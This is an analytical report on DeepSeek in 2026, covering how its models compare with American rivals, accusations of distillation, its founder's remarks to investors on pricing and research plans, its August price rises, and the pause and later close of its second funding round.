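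The gap varied widely by subject. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, the models had to rewrite software tools in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a private set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

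DeepSeek's researchers wrote in their technical paper on V4 that it trailed the most advanced models by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes the same estimate and adds that the gap felt larger in use. By that estimate, DeepSeek had already achieved in April the lag that Liang described in May as a goal. Liang's private assessment was less favorable than the company's published one, which is unusual for a founder raising money.

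CAISI attributes the discrepancy to the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked comparable to American models only two months old, but it fell behind on tests DeepSeek had not reported. Public benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune a model for the kinds of tasks they expect. Developers who are behind have a particular incentive to do this, because matching the leader's published scores is the easiest way to attract attention. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open models do worse than closed models on private tests, and warns that its estimates of the gap may therefore be too low.

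Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July raised the same problem. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the belief that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 was still five points behind Fable 5 on Epoch's index, so it had shortened the lag but not eliminated it.

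The Decoder suggests that CAISI, the government centre, probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. Outsiders also cannot check private tests such as PortBench. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced the company's own score on the graduate-level science questions. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in an earlier evaluation it had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost as well as performance.

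The eight-month estimate is credible mainly because Epoch's index, which relies mostly on different tests, also puts V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a somewhat smaller gap. NDTV reports that the institute placed V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, and put the gap for most of 2025 at six to ten months. The trend is less certain than the size of the gap, because a single strong release such as K3 can change the trend.

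### Distillation

American companies and officials also dispute how the Chinese models became so good. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. This is a normal way to make a small version of one's own model. Doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, and it lets the developer gain some of the benefit of the competitor's compute and labelling while paying only for the answers.

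In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was threatening Chinese developers over alleged intellectual property theft.

If DeepSeek distilled on a large scale, the measured lag would not change, because its models would be just as capable in use, but it would be a poor guide to what the company could do alone. "A twentieth of the compute" would also be misleading, because some of the work was done on American chips. A company that depends on a competitor's answers will find it hard to overtake that competitor, and would fall further behind if it lost access to them.

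There is little public evidence that DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to it, less than 1% of the total, although a small number of well-chosen answers can be valuable in post-training. When Nature published the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, but that web pages in their training data contained some of it. Distillation also cannot account for the many compute-saving methods that DeepSeek has published and other developers have adopted.

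Distillation would also help to explain Liang's remarks about labelled data. Answers from a stronger model are a cheap substitute for examples written by experts. But if DeepSeek had been able to rely on such answers, it would have had little reason to assign half of its core researchers to labelling.

### American models that were not on sale

All these measurements compare models that the testers could use. Companies finish models some time before releasing them, and sometimes withhold the best ones because of safety, cost or competition. Epoch AI gives this as a second reason its estimates may understate the gap.

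Anthropic's Mythos is the usual example of a model held back from release. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, argues that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, was less than two months behind the models then on public sale. But Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, and the author thinks this alone made the true gap about six months. Chinese developers also hold models back, though the post assumes that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

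Whether a comparison should count unreleased models depends on its purpose. A customer choosing between DeepSeek and OpenAI can only buy released models. Unreleased models matter more to a government worried about cyberattacks, or to a laboratory using its best model to speed up its own research.

Liang seems to have had them in mind. He told the investors that DeepSeek's model, at its present size, would end up close to comparable competitors in speed and quality, but that there was still a considerable gap with one much larger, unpublished model. The transcription software garbled that model's name, which may have been Mythos. He did not think DeepSeek could close the gap with a model of its current size, and it had not yet started training its larger one. If he was comparing DeepSeek with this unpublished model, a lag of one to two years was a much more reasonable estimate than the public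 benchmarks suggest.

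## What Liang told investors about profit, open models and research

Liang was as guarded about profits as about catching up with the Americans. In the transcript, he tells investors that DeepSeek exists to build AGI and that the chatbot and the API are by-products. He says a few people can keep the API running, with no sales staff or customer service. According to ChinaTalk, the company considered closing its consumer products at one point in 2025, but people kept using them.

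Liang proposed that investors fund research with no delivery date, while sales to businesses covered a growing part of the cost. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* that Liang did not want to build the next ByteDance or Tencent. Liang thought that if the research succeeded, the commercial opportunities would be so large that there was no need to plan for them now.

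He defended his "restraint" as a way to win. AI might one day account for 10% or 20% of the economy, he said, but a company that set out to take 5% of world output would lose to one content with 1%, which would in turn lose to one content with 0.1%. The only lower limit is the share a company needs to survive. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so even 0.1% would be over $100 billion, and investors could still do very well. But the argument also applies to DeepSeek, because another company may be willing to take even less.

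### The ten-month payback

Liang said DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new equipment earns back its cost in about ten months. Suppose a server costs 3 million yuan and brings in 300,000 yuan a month. Leaving out electricity and staff:

3 million ÷ 300,000 = 10 months

300,000 × 60 months = 18 million yuan over five years

The server brings in six times its cost over a five-year life, which is evidently what Liang meant by "six times" profit, although strictly the profit is five times the cost. Over three years, it would bring in only 3.6 times its cost. The calculation also assumes that customers keep the server busy. If it stood idle half the time, it would take 20 months to earn back its cost.

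DeepSeek's accounts show roughly the same multiple. The API's gross margin was 82.9%, so revenue was 5.8 times direct costs. According to ChinaTalk, a calculation that DeepSeek published for R1 in February 2025 showed daily income of $562,027 and a profit of 545% on costs, which makes revenue about 6.5 times costs. That income was theoretical. DeepSeek's reported revenue for all of 2025, about 50 million yuan, equals only 13 days of it, so the calculation must have counted a lot of free use as paid.

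Liang believed he could charge more. He said that doubling the price would hardly change demand, so his income would nearly double. An investor wrote that a ten-month payback was already too profitable. Liang agreed that he could cut the price but saw no point, since everyone could afford it. He expected the multiple to fall eventually to three or four.

In 2024 Liang told 暗涌 (Waves) that DeepSeek would neither sell at a loss nor make excessive profits, and claimed only a slight margin. Six times the cost of a server is much more than that, though the money also has to pay for research and the free chatbot.

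### Charging for a model that anyone can download

Liang said the models DeepSeek publishes are the same ones it runs for its own customers, and that it would not keep a better version for itself. ChinaTalk notes that all DeepSeek models since R1 carry the MIT licence, which allows free commercial use.

DeepSeek can still sell access because running a large model cheaply is difficult. Liang thought Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times DeepSeek's, since neither had done the same engineering work. If a rival needs four of the invented servers to handle the traffic that DeepSeek handles with one, the sum becomes:

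4 × 3 million ÷ 300,000 = 40 months

Liang claimed that third parties could make no profit at his prices. On these numbers the rival would make one after more than three years, which is an unattractive wait when chips age quickly and prices usually fall. A company that wants to use DeepSeek's model without buying hardware therefore has good reason to buy from DeepSeek.

Liang acknowledged that this protection works only while DeepSeek's own prices are low. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its costs, he said, a much less efficient host could undercut it.

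### From reasoning to robots

Liang described progress towards AGI as a staircase on which each step uses the ones below it. Step-by-step reasoning, which R1 had made famous, followed language models as the advance of 2025. The step for 2026 was agents, models that use tools and carry out a task over many stages. He thought agents would also reach their limits and still be unable to replace an employee.

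The missing ability was continual learning. After two months at a company, a new employee understands what "fetch Xiao Wang" means. Users have to tell an AI model each time who Xiao Wang is, what he does and where to find him. In The Low Down's translation, Liang says that nobody has found a method that really works, and that none of DeepSeek's own promising ideas has succeeded yet.

A model that could keep learning would then help to develop its successor. Liang called this stage the singularity, but expected the change to be long and gradual. He said DeepSeek's next model was meant first to be useful to DeepSeek itself, because that was the fastest route to AGI. He put coding agents ahead of agents for finance or medicine because coding agents have so many other uses.

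Liang put robots last in his plan, though he thought they might be the company's final destination, because people need food, housing and transport more than they need computers. He wanted to wait until AI could do most of the development, since building robots sooner would take a great deal of data and tedious human labour. He ruled out work on video generation and on world models, which predict how physical surroundings change, because he saw no connection with the next steps. He considered models that handle images worth building, but only as a component.

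The order makes sense if continual learning can be solved soon. If it takes ten years, DeepSeek will have spent that time waiting for a helper it still doesn't have, while other companies collect data from real robots.

### Keeping the team together

Liang was most worried about losing people. He told investors that DeepSeek was certain to achieve AGI if the team stayed together, and that any other problem would delay it by a year or so at most. He also said the company lacked neither money nor resources, although in the same meeting he blamed the whole gap with the United States on a shortage of resources. He may have meant that a shortage of chips would only delay AGI, while losing the team could prevent DeepSeek from achieving it.

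Liang relied on working conditions as well as stock options to keep staff. Assigned work, such as preparing a model for release, should take up no more than half of an employee's time. Researchers can spend the rest on their own ideas, without performance targets, if there are enough chips. They seldom work overtime, partly because DeepSeek turns down so many projects. Liang said he made decisions by consensus and could not push through something his colleagues did not want. This might not reassure shareholders as much as he intended, since the legal structure of the first round gave him nearly all the formal power.

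### What an investor was buying

The strongest point in Liang's favour was that DeepSeek had attracted customers with very little effort. It had 129 million monthly users in June 2026, third in China behind ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, according to Yicai, which cites the research firm QuestMobile. Its losses were also small for the industry. The Chinese news site 环球网 reports that Zhipu lost about 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million. That was roughly five times DeepSeek's loss that year.

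Liang's hope of a few hundred million dollars in business revenue in 2026 was realistic. If DeepSeek followed the $70 million of January to July with five months at July's annualised rate of $400 million to $500 million, the total for the year would be:

70 + (5 ÷ 12 × 400) ≈ $237 million

70 + (5 ÷ 12 × 500) ≈ $278 million

These sums leave out any further growth and the price rises of August.

Liang also offered a weaker fallback argument. In the worst case, he said, technical progress would stop and DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling API access, which would be enough to support a listed company. But customers would leave for better models if progress stopped only at DeepSeek, and if it stopped everywhere, rivals would have time to copy DeepSeek's engineering and cut their costs. API sales could support a listed company in either case, but probably not one worth 350 billion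 yuan.

Liang gave shareholders other reasons to hesitate. He said he had not worked out DeepSeek's business model in China, and that any time spent discussing commercial plans in the previous three years would have been wasted. He offered to help competitors, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, reproduce DeepSeek's results. He did not believe developers of large models could keep most of the profit from AI, and he explained why the industry's margins had to fall.

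Low costs also matter less if the models are not good enough. Yicai reports that by September DeepSeek had dropped to 15th place in the ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen.

Nobody seems to have asked Liang about safety. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting, and suggests that he may worry less about them and consider AGI worth pursuing for its own sake. The omission is striking because he was proposing to build models that develop their own successors and probably to publish the strongest ones, and a company cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. It is weak evidence about what DeepSeek does internally, since the meeting was about money and the transcript has gaps. But investors also had a financial reason to ask about safety, because a serious accident or a new law could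 end open releases.

### The price rises of August

On 22 May, two days after the meeting, DeepSeek made a 75% cut in V4-Pro's price permanent, according to *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026). The cut fits Liang's story about reducing a model's price to a quarter, but it lasted less than three months.

In mid-July the company said it would soon double its prices at busy times of day. On 6 August a separate notice, reproduced in 金融界's *DeepSeek公告：API服务将大幅涨价* (2026) ("DeepSeek notice: API prices to rise sharply"), warned customers to expect a large general increase. The new prices took effect on 17 August, Beijing time. The dollar figures below are per million tokens of output and come from Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026).

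| Model | Old price | New price, peak hours | New price, other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $1.32 | $0.66 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $3.96 | $1.98 |

Some charges rose much more. V4-Pro's price for cached input, text the system has recently processed and can reuse, rose 1,100% at peak hours, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). Agents send the same long history to the model at every step, so this increase fell hardest on developers building agents, the group Liang most wanted to serve.

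DeepSeek said it raised prices to allocate resources more reasonably. Charging double for seven busy hours encourages customers to move work to the night, but DeepSeek's reason does not explain why the cheaper rate also more than doubled. If Liang was right that demand barely responds to price, a general increase would raise revenue substantially while doing little to reduce the load on the servers.

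A customer who uses V4-Flash evenly around the clock now pays about three times as much for output. If DeepSeek's costs were unchanged, the ten-month payback would shrink to a little over three months. The increase contradicts what Liang told investors in May, unless those costs had also roughly tripled. That is possible, because chips were scarce and he tied the rule to the market price of equipment, but DeepSeek has published no figures that would show whether it happened. DeepSeek still charges far less than Anthropic, which charges $50 for the same amount of output from Fable 5.

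The increase also tested his argument about open weights. In the invented example, tripling the price cuts the inefficient rival's payback period from 40 months to about 13, which makes hosting DeepSeek's models a much better business. On 15 August APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to AI models, still described the versions hosted by Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance's BytePlus as more expensive routes that it used when DeepSeek ran short of capacity. Two days later, APIYI's *DeepSeek Peak-Tier Pricing Is Now Live, Plus Two BytePlus-Relayed Legacy Snapshots* (2026) listed an older V4-Flash from BytePlus at less than DeepSeek's peak price for input and output, though not for cached text. Because the older model is weaker and DeepSeek charges its peak price only part of the time, the listing shows only the beginning of the competition that Liang had said high prices would attract.

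DeepSeek appears to have kept Liang's promise about open models. BytePlus was hosting the 31 July version of V4-Flash by mid-August, which suggests that competitors could get the weights almost at once.

### Engineers, products and robots

On 7 September Cui Tianyi, who leads the team behind DeepSeek's agent software, Harness, advertised about 150 jobs, all in engineering and none in AI research (Tao, 2026, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*). Cui said that the numbers of machines, training runs, users and requests were growing so fast that DeepSeek had to rewrite many of its systems.

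The recruitment fits the order in which Liang planned to do the research. Many of the engineers would work on the research platform or on the thousands of isolated test environments in which DeepSeek trains its agents. In December, TechNode's *DeepSeek recruits for office and computer-use AI agent teams* (2026) reported further hiring for agents that do office work or operate a computer, which also belong to the step Liang had named for 2026. But some of the September posts were for the API and online services, so his claim that a few people could look after them no longer held.

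The new product department departs more clearly from what Liang told investors. He had said that it was too early to concentrate on products, that this would remain true for the foreseeable future, and that he hoped other companies would build the applications. *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* ("Yang Zhilin's taste, Liang Wenfeng's restraint"; 李, 2026) reports that in October DeepSeek combined Harness, its website, its app and its developer platform under Cui. In November the Harness team opened an account on the video site Bilibili, announced 1.54 million daily users and began to plan a marketplace for plug-ins, with free tokens as rewards.

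The contradiction is only partial. Harness is a general agent of the kind Liang wanted, and its plug-ins leave much of the work to outsiders. Cui had joined DeepSeek to run the new team in March, two months before the meeting, so Liang was already investing in a product when he played products down. DeepSeek began to court users only in the autumn. 李 expects Liang's restraint to be properly tested when products and research compete for the same engineers.

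DeepSeek also started work on robots earlier than his order implied. On 1 December Yicai found robotics listed on the company's careers page as part of a research job on models that understand images. Recruiters quoted by DoNews (2026) said the hiring was small and mostly of interns and new graduates, though some of the work was on the robots' bodies as well as their models. In August DeepSeek had bought 141 million yuan of shares in the robot maker Unitree's initial public offering, and it reportedly backed two robotics start-ups afterwards.

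These steps conflict with the sequence Liang gave, since DeepSeek has not announced a solution to continual learning, let alone a model that develops its own successor. But they do not yet amount to a change of strategy. The Unitree stake cost less than 0.3% of what the first round raised, and a few junior researchers can prepare for later work without diverting many chips. Competitors may have pushed DeepSeek to start sooner, since MiniMax is also recruiting for robotics, according to Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026).

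## The pause of 25 July and what it meant for investors

Investors in DeepSeek's second funding round expected to sign investment agreements in late July. On Saturday 25 July, Fan and Li reported that the company had told some of them orally that they would not be signing in the coming days. DeepSeek might resume the deal later, and it was unclear whether it had informed all the prospective investors. According to the report, the suspension stemmed "in part" from Liang's frustration over online reports of his remarks. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

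The pause was reported on 25 July. Fan and Li do not say exactly when DeepSeek notified investors, but they place it days after the remarks went viral. The PDF appeared on the evening of 22 July, so DeepSeek probably told investors between 23 and 25 July.

Bloomberg's sources were people familiar with the matter who asked for anonymity because the talks were private. If they were investors or their advisers, they knew at first hand that the signing was off, but they could only have heard Liang's reasons from DeepSeek or guessed them. The words "in part" imply at least one other reason, which the report does not give.

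Later reporting supports the account of a pause. *DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元* ("DeepSeek restarts fundraising at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan"; 邹, 2026) reports that several investors told the business magazine Caijing the round had suddenly stopped in late July. Some investors on a waiting list had heard that the signing was deferred. However, 邹 cites only earlier media reports for the reason, so the link to Liang's frustration still depends on Bloomberg's sources.

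On 26 July a DeepSeek insider told Sina Tech, a Chinese technology news service, that the story was "not credible" and that outside reports were mostly false or guesswork. The insider was responding to several rumours at once: that the leak had affected the round, that Liang had halted it, that he had ordered a review of how the company communicates with investors, and that preparations for a stock-market listing might stop too. This general dismissal does not establish which of the rumours were wrong. 한 (2026), in *딥시크, 창업자 발언 유출에 2차 펀딩 중단?* ("DeepSeek halts second funding over leak of founder's remarks?"), also notes that the comment is not enough to work out what happened.

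An unnamed insider had also denied fundraising news in February 2025, dismissing as a rumour The Information's report that DeepSeek was considering outside money (Xu, 2025, *DeepSeek Source Denies Chinese AI Startup Is Mulling Outside Funding, Report Says*). DeepSeek took no outside money for more than a year after that, so the earlier denial gives little reason to distrust the one in July. The accounts Caijing collected from investors give a better reason to distrust the July denial, at least about the pause.

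### How the story hardened

The first Chinese summaries appeared within minutes. At 23:22 Beijing time on 25 July, the news service PANews accurately described Liang's displeasure as one of the reasons for the pause. At 23:40, 中财网, a Chinese financial news site, wrote that his displeasure had led to the pause and gave no other reason. At 00:05 on 26 July, the same site published *DeepSeek二轮融资突然暂停 5000亿估值计划生变* (2026) ("DeepSeek's second round suddenly paused, 500 billion valuation plan in doubt"), which called Liang's displeasure the main reason.

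By the next morning, an article from the web portal 凤凰网, *梁文锋不满投资人泄露内部文件，DeepSeek新一轮融资或暂停* ("Liang Wenfeng unhappy that investors leaked internal documents, DeepSeek's new round may be paused"), had added the claims that Liang called off the talks himself, ordered a review of disclosure procedures and stopped work on the listing. The article credits Bloomberg for Liang's displeasure but gives no source for the rest, so readers could easily mistake all of it for Bloomberg's reporting. Fan and Li do not mention a review, and they write that DeepSeek had begun preparing for a listing and might file as soon as 2026.

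English-language versions introduced other errors. The Next Web's *DeepSeek pauses its second fundraising round after founder’s leaked investor comments* says Liang personally told investors, whereas Bloomberg names only the company. It also dates Bloomberg's report to Friday, a day early. Noqta's *DeepSeek Pauses $71 Billion Funding Round After Founder's Investor Remarks Leak* (2026) says DeepSeek told investors on Saturday 25 July, confusing the day of the notice with the day of the report. It also rules out a financing dispute as the trigger, though Bloomberg had not ruled out other causes.

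The entry in the OECD's incident database attributed the pause to revelations about illegal chip purchases. Bloomberg's report mentions dependence on Nvidia but no illegality or investigation. Some outlets repeated the story correctly. For example, PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Reportedly Suspends Funding Round Ahead of IPO* kept the qualifier "in part" and the right date.

### Possible reasons for the pause

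Liang's frustration is the only reason for the pause that reported evidence supports. Fan and Li write that he was frustrated over the online reports, so he may have resented the publicity, the person who leaked the recording, or both. ChinaTalk describes him as reportedly "so furious" that he paused the round, but does not name a source for "furious".

Annoyance with the audience of the May meeting could explain why DeepSeek stopped a deal in July, because the two groups of investors overlapped. 邹 reports that the candidates for the second round included first-round shareholders considering buying more and institutions that had failed to get into the first round. People from either group could have attended the May meeting, so DeepSeek may have been about to sign with whoever had leaked the recording.

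This makes it plausible that Liang wanted time to find the leaker, or at least to exclude anyone he suspected. ChinaTalk asks who in the audience had a motive to undermine him, but names no suspect. The timing would make sense, because DeepSeek could easily drop an investor before signing, while afterwards the investor would be a shareholder with a right to confidential figures. But no report with identifiable sourcing describes a search, and finding the leaker would have been difficult because many funds had attended. This explanation is an inference, and the unsourced story about a review of disclosure procedures does little to support it.

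Concern about Beijing is also an inference. The Next Web notes that the remarks were awkward while the Chinese government was promoting the idea that its companies were rapidly catching up. On 27 July, two days after Bloomberg's report, China's commerce ministry responded to American threats to investigate and punish Chinese AI companies for allegedly stealing technology through distillation. The ministry argued that Chinese models came out at nearly the same time as the leading American ones and were already ahead in some abilities, according to the National Business Daily. Yet Chinese readers had just been quoting Liang, the country's most famous AI founder, as saying that China was perhaps a year behind.

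There was also reason to worry about Washington, because the transcript included the remark about noncompliant chips and American officials had already accused DeepSeek of using smuggled ones. Hsiao (2026) mentions geopolitical scrutiny in the headline, *DeepSeek reportedly pauses second funding round amid market and geopolitical scrutiny*. However, the ministry was answering a charge about distillation, which Washington had made before the transcript spread. Neither government is known to have asked DeepSeek to stop the round. An official inquiry would probably also have lasted longer than the pause, which was over by 5 August.

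The planned listing gave DeepSeek another reason for caution. Since 2021 China's securities regulator has required companies applying to list to explain in their prospectus who bought shares in the previous 12 months, why, and at what price. If DeepSeek filed in 2026, its prospectus would have to cover every investor in both rounds. Lawyers would also want the prospectus to agree with what the founder had told investors about revenue, chips and competitors, much of which was now public. A short delay to check these points would be sensible, but no source has reported a delay for this purpose.

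It is harder to believe that the pause was a bargaining tactic. Investors already wanted more shares than DeepSeek was selling. A person involved in the first round told 邹 that investors had offered more than 100 billion yuan for a round that took 50 billion. If Liang had wanted a better price, he could have asked for it without stopping the talks. When they resumed, the pre-money valuation was about 500 billion yuan, which matched Reuters' figure and was only 4% above the minimum Bloomberg had reported before the pause. The size of the round also stayed at the 50 billion yuan that The Information had reported on 14 July.

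Somewhat more evidence points to a reshuffle of investors. When Caijing reported the restart, some institutions that had been pursuing DeepSeek said they had not been told about it and that their talks were still on hold. DeepSeek may have dropped them deliberately. It may also have been contacting investors one at a time, since both the company and the investors still in talks wanted to keep the restart quiet.

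Trouble with DeepSeek's next model might also have contributed to the pause. An investor close to DeepSeek told Caijing in late July that the company was under considerable pressure in training. The finished version of V4 was due in mid-July, but only the smaller V4-Flash had arrived by 31 July, without the larger V4-Pro. Moonshot had meanwhile released Kimi K3 to great acclaim. Investors value these companies largely on their latest models, so Liang had a reason to wait until he had something new to show them. The talks resumed within a week of V4-Flash's release, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has reported that the delay influenced him.

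The leak remains the most likely trigger because it explains why the round stopped just before signing. The model's delay and the listing were already known problems when DeepSeek opened the round in mid-July. They may have made Liang more willing to stop, and vetting the investors again would have been a sensible use of the pause.

### What waiting cost each group

Prospective investors had the weakest position, since they had signed nothing. But those who eventually got in lost very little. Suppose an investor had been ready to pay 1 billion yuan at Bloomberg's minimum valuation, in a round of 50 billion, and paid the same sum at the later price:

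1 ÷ (480 + 50) = 0.189% of DeepSeek

1 ÷ (500 + 50) = 0.182% of DeepSeek

The second stake is about 3.6% smaller, but the loss would be zero if the company had been asking for 500 billion all along, which is consistent with Reuters' figure. An investor that DeepSeek did not call back lost the whole opportunity and whatever it had spent on lawyers. Funds that had raised money from their own backers specifically for DeepSeek also had to decide whether to hold it or return it.

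Shareholders from the first round kept exactly what they had bought. The pause postponed a higher valuation for their shares, but the five-year lock-up would have stopped most of them from selling at that price anyway. It also postponed their dilution. At a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, a second round of 50 billion would reduce the stake of 0.8265% in Korrun's filing as follows:

0.8265% × 500 ÷ 550 = 0.751%

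First-round investors who wanted more shares could not use their preferential right to join a later round during the pause. They were also natural suspects in the leak, because the transcript came from a meeting held for them. A shareholder who wanted Liang's goodwill therefore had little to gain from complaining about the delay.

The important step for employees had come in June, when outside investors bought shares and gave the employees' options a credible value, which the pause did not undo. A second round at 500 billion yuan would have raised the valuation by about 43%, on 邹's figures, and made the options worth more on paper. Recruiters could have used this to attract candidates for the 33 kinds of position DeepSeek had advertised in late June, but a two-week delay is unlikely to have deterred many candidates. No report connects a resignation with the pause.

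In June, GMT Eight reported a ban on investors recruiting DeepSeek's staff. The second round might also have extended that ban to new investors, who were free to recruit the company's staff until they signed.

Liang could afford to wait longer than anyone else, because the first round had raised far more than the 20 billion yuan he hoped to spend on chips in 2026. At the rate of January to July, DeepSeek was losing about 1.2 billion yuan a year. Even if it also spent 20 billion on chips every year, the first round would last for:

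50 billion ÷ (20 billion + 1.2 billion) ≈ 2.4 years

This leaves out hiring and the company's own chip project, which could shorten the period considerably, but neither required new money in August. If Liang was right that a chip shortage was holding DeepSeek back, a few weeks without the second round's money would hardly have reduced the number of chips it could buy.

At High-Flyer, Liang's other business, all nine funds with published results fell by more than 20% in July, and only one was still slightly up for the year, according to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng quietly raises another 50 billion as several of his quant funds turn negative for the year"). Similar funds fell across the industry. High-Flyer still managed more than 70 billion yuan and had returned an average of 57% in 2025.

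High-Flyer also made a lucky gain during the pause on shares it had bought in the initial public offering of the memory-chip maker CXMT, which rose 466% on 27 July, its first day of trading. 虎嗅网 puts Liang's personal share of the paper profit at about 724 million yuan, slightly more than DeepSeek had lost since January. Losses in his funds might have made outside money more attractive in the long run, but they did not force him to resume talks with investors.

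### Shares, rivals and the listing

Chinese shares rose on Monday 27 July, the first trading day after Bloomberg's report. The Shanghai index gained 1.15%, according to *A股收评：三大指数集体上涨，长鑫科技上市首日收涨465.82%*, a market report from TMTPost's Chinese edition (钛媒体). Shares in CATL, DeepSeek's second-largest outside investor in the first round, climbed more than 4%. CATL had just reported a 42% rise in half-year profit and announced a record share buyback, either of which explains the gain better than anything at DeepSeek.

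Nvidia fell about 5% in New York that day, while an index of Chinese companies listed there rose 2.5%, the National Business Daily reports. The transcript is unlikely to have caused Nvidia's fall, since it described how badly China needs the company's chips. Memory-chip companies fell even more sharply, which suggests that investors were selling chip shares more broadly.

The next morning, Zhipu and MiniMax, DeepSeek's listed rivals, each fell more than 10% in Hong Kong. 董's *创业板跌超5%，光刻机逆势活跃* ("ChiNext falls over 5% as lithography shares buck the trend") links their fall to Moonshot, which had just let the public download Kimi K3. Chip shares also fell, following the American market, while Tencent, the largest outside investor in DeepSeek, rose. None of these movements can be attributed to the pause, and a delay at a private company would have had to be very important to have a noticeable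 effect on share prices amid so much other news.

Moonshot had the best chance of benefiting from the pause, but no investor is reported to have switched to it from DeepSeek as a result. In late July Moonshot completed a round at a valuation of about $31.5 billion and immediately opened another at $50 billion, which it planned to finish in August before applying to list later in the year. Investors could have moved money set aside for DeepSeek to Moonshot. 邹 attributes the change in Moonshot's fortunes to the release of K3. Before the release, middlemen had spent days trying to sell allocations that nobody wanted, and some existing shares sold at a valuation of $18 billion. Afterwards, sellers raised their prices.

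There is very little evidence that Liang postponed DeepSeek's own listing. On 14 July The Information reported that the company was planning a possible public offering in Shanghai in 2027, and Bloomberg reported that it might file in 2026. Both reports can be true, since an application takes months to review. Fan and Li repeated the possible 2026 filing in the same article that revealed the pause. 凤凰网 published the claim of a postponement the following morning without giving a source, and Sina Tech treated it as a market rumour when it asked the DeepSeek insider for a response. ChinaTalk later wrote that Liang had reportedly pushed back the listing plans "once more", also without naming a source. DeepSeek had not publicly committed to a listing date, so there was no official timetable to delay.

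## The round resumes and closes, August to December 2026

The second round resumed within two weeks. On 5 August Caijing reported, citing several people involved in the deal, that DeepSeek was again raising 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan and planned to sign the contracts in late August. DeepSeek did not answer Caijing's questions, according to DoNews, and TechNode cautioned that the terms and timing were not final.

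The Taiwanese financial site cnyes reported that both sides asked for discretion this time. No report names the earlier candidates who had heard nothing about the restart, so it is impossible to check whether they joined the round later.

### From 50 billion yuan to 105.5 billion

By the end of August no signing had been reported, although preparations had begun. Yicai found that Hangzhou Chengyan, the limited partnership that would hold the new investors' shares, was set up that month. On 9 September the financial news service Zhitong Finance relayed a report that the round was nearly finished, still at 50 billion yuan.

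Four weeks later the round had grown well beyond that. Bloomberg reported on 6 October that DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan and might reach almost 100 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had completed the round at $15 billion, or about 100 billion yuan. The Information reported the same sum that day and, on 30 October, a more exact figure of 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) ("DeepSeek's second round revealed to be 105.5 billion yuan").

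Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal attribute the doubling to demand from investors, which Bloomberg says rose after DeepSeek released its latest model. The finished version of V4-Pro, which investors had been waiting for in July, came out on 13 August, according to TMTPost.

The Information looked at DeepSeek's own reasons. Its report, summarised in Zhidx's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) ("Details of Liang Wenfeng's 100-billion-yuan round revealed"), says the company wanted more money because Nvidia's chips were getting dearer and because the AI boom might end. Two people told The Information that a server with eight B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million during the four months of the round. If DeepSeek spent everything on such servers, the planned and final sums would buy:

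50 billion ÷ 15 million × 8 ≈ 26,700 chips

105.5 billion ÷ 19 million × 8 ≈ 44,400 chips

The second figure is not far below the 50,000 chips that Liang thought one of the largest models would need. But the original 26,700 chips would have cost only 63 billion yuan at the new price, so the price increase accounts for 13 billion of the extra 55 billion. The first round had also covered the 20 billion yuan that Liang hoped to spend on chips in 2026.

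Fear of a slump explains more of the increase. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu had fallen sharply, partly because early investors sold once their lock-ups ended. A company that expects money to become scarce has reason to raise it early. The two rounds brought in about 156.5 billion yuan, including Liang's own 20 billion. At the spending rate used earlier for the first round, about 21 billion yuan a year, that would last more than seven years. DeepSeek's spending will probably grow, but the company is unlikely to need investors again soon.

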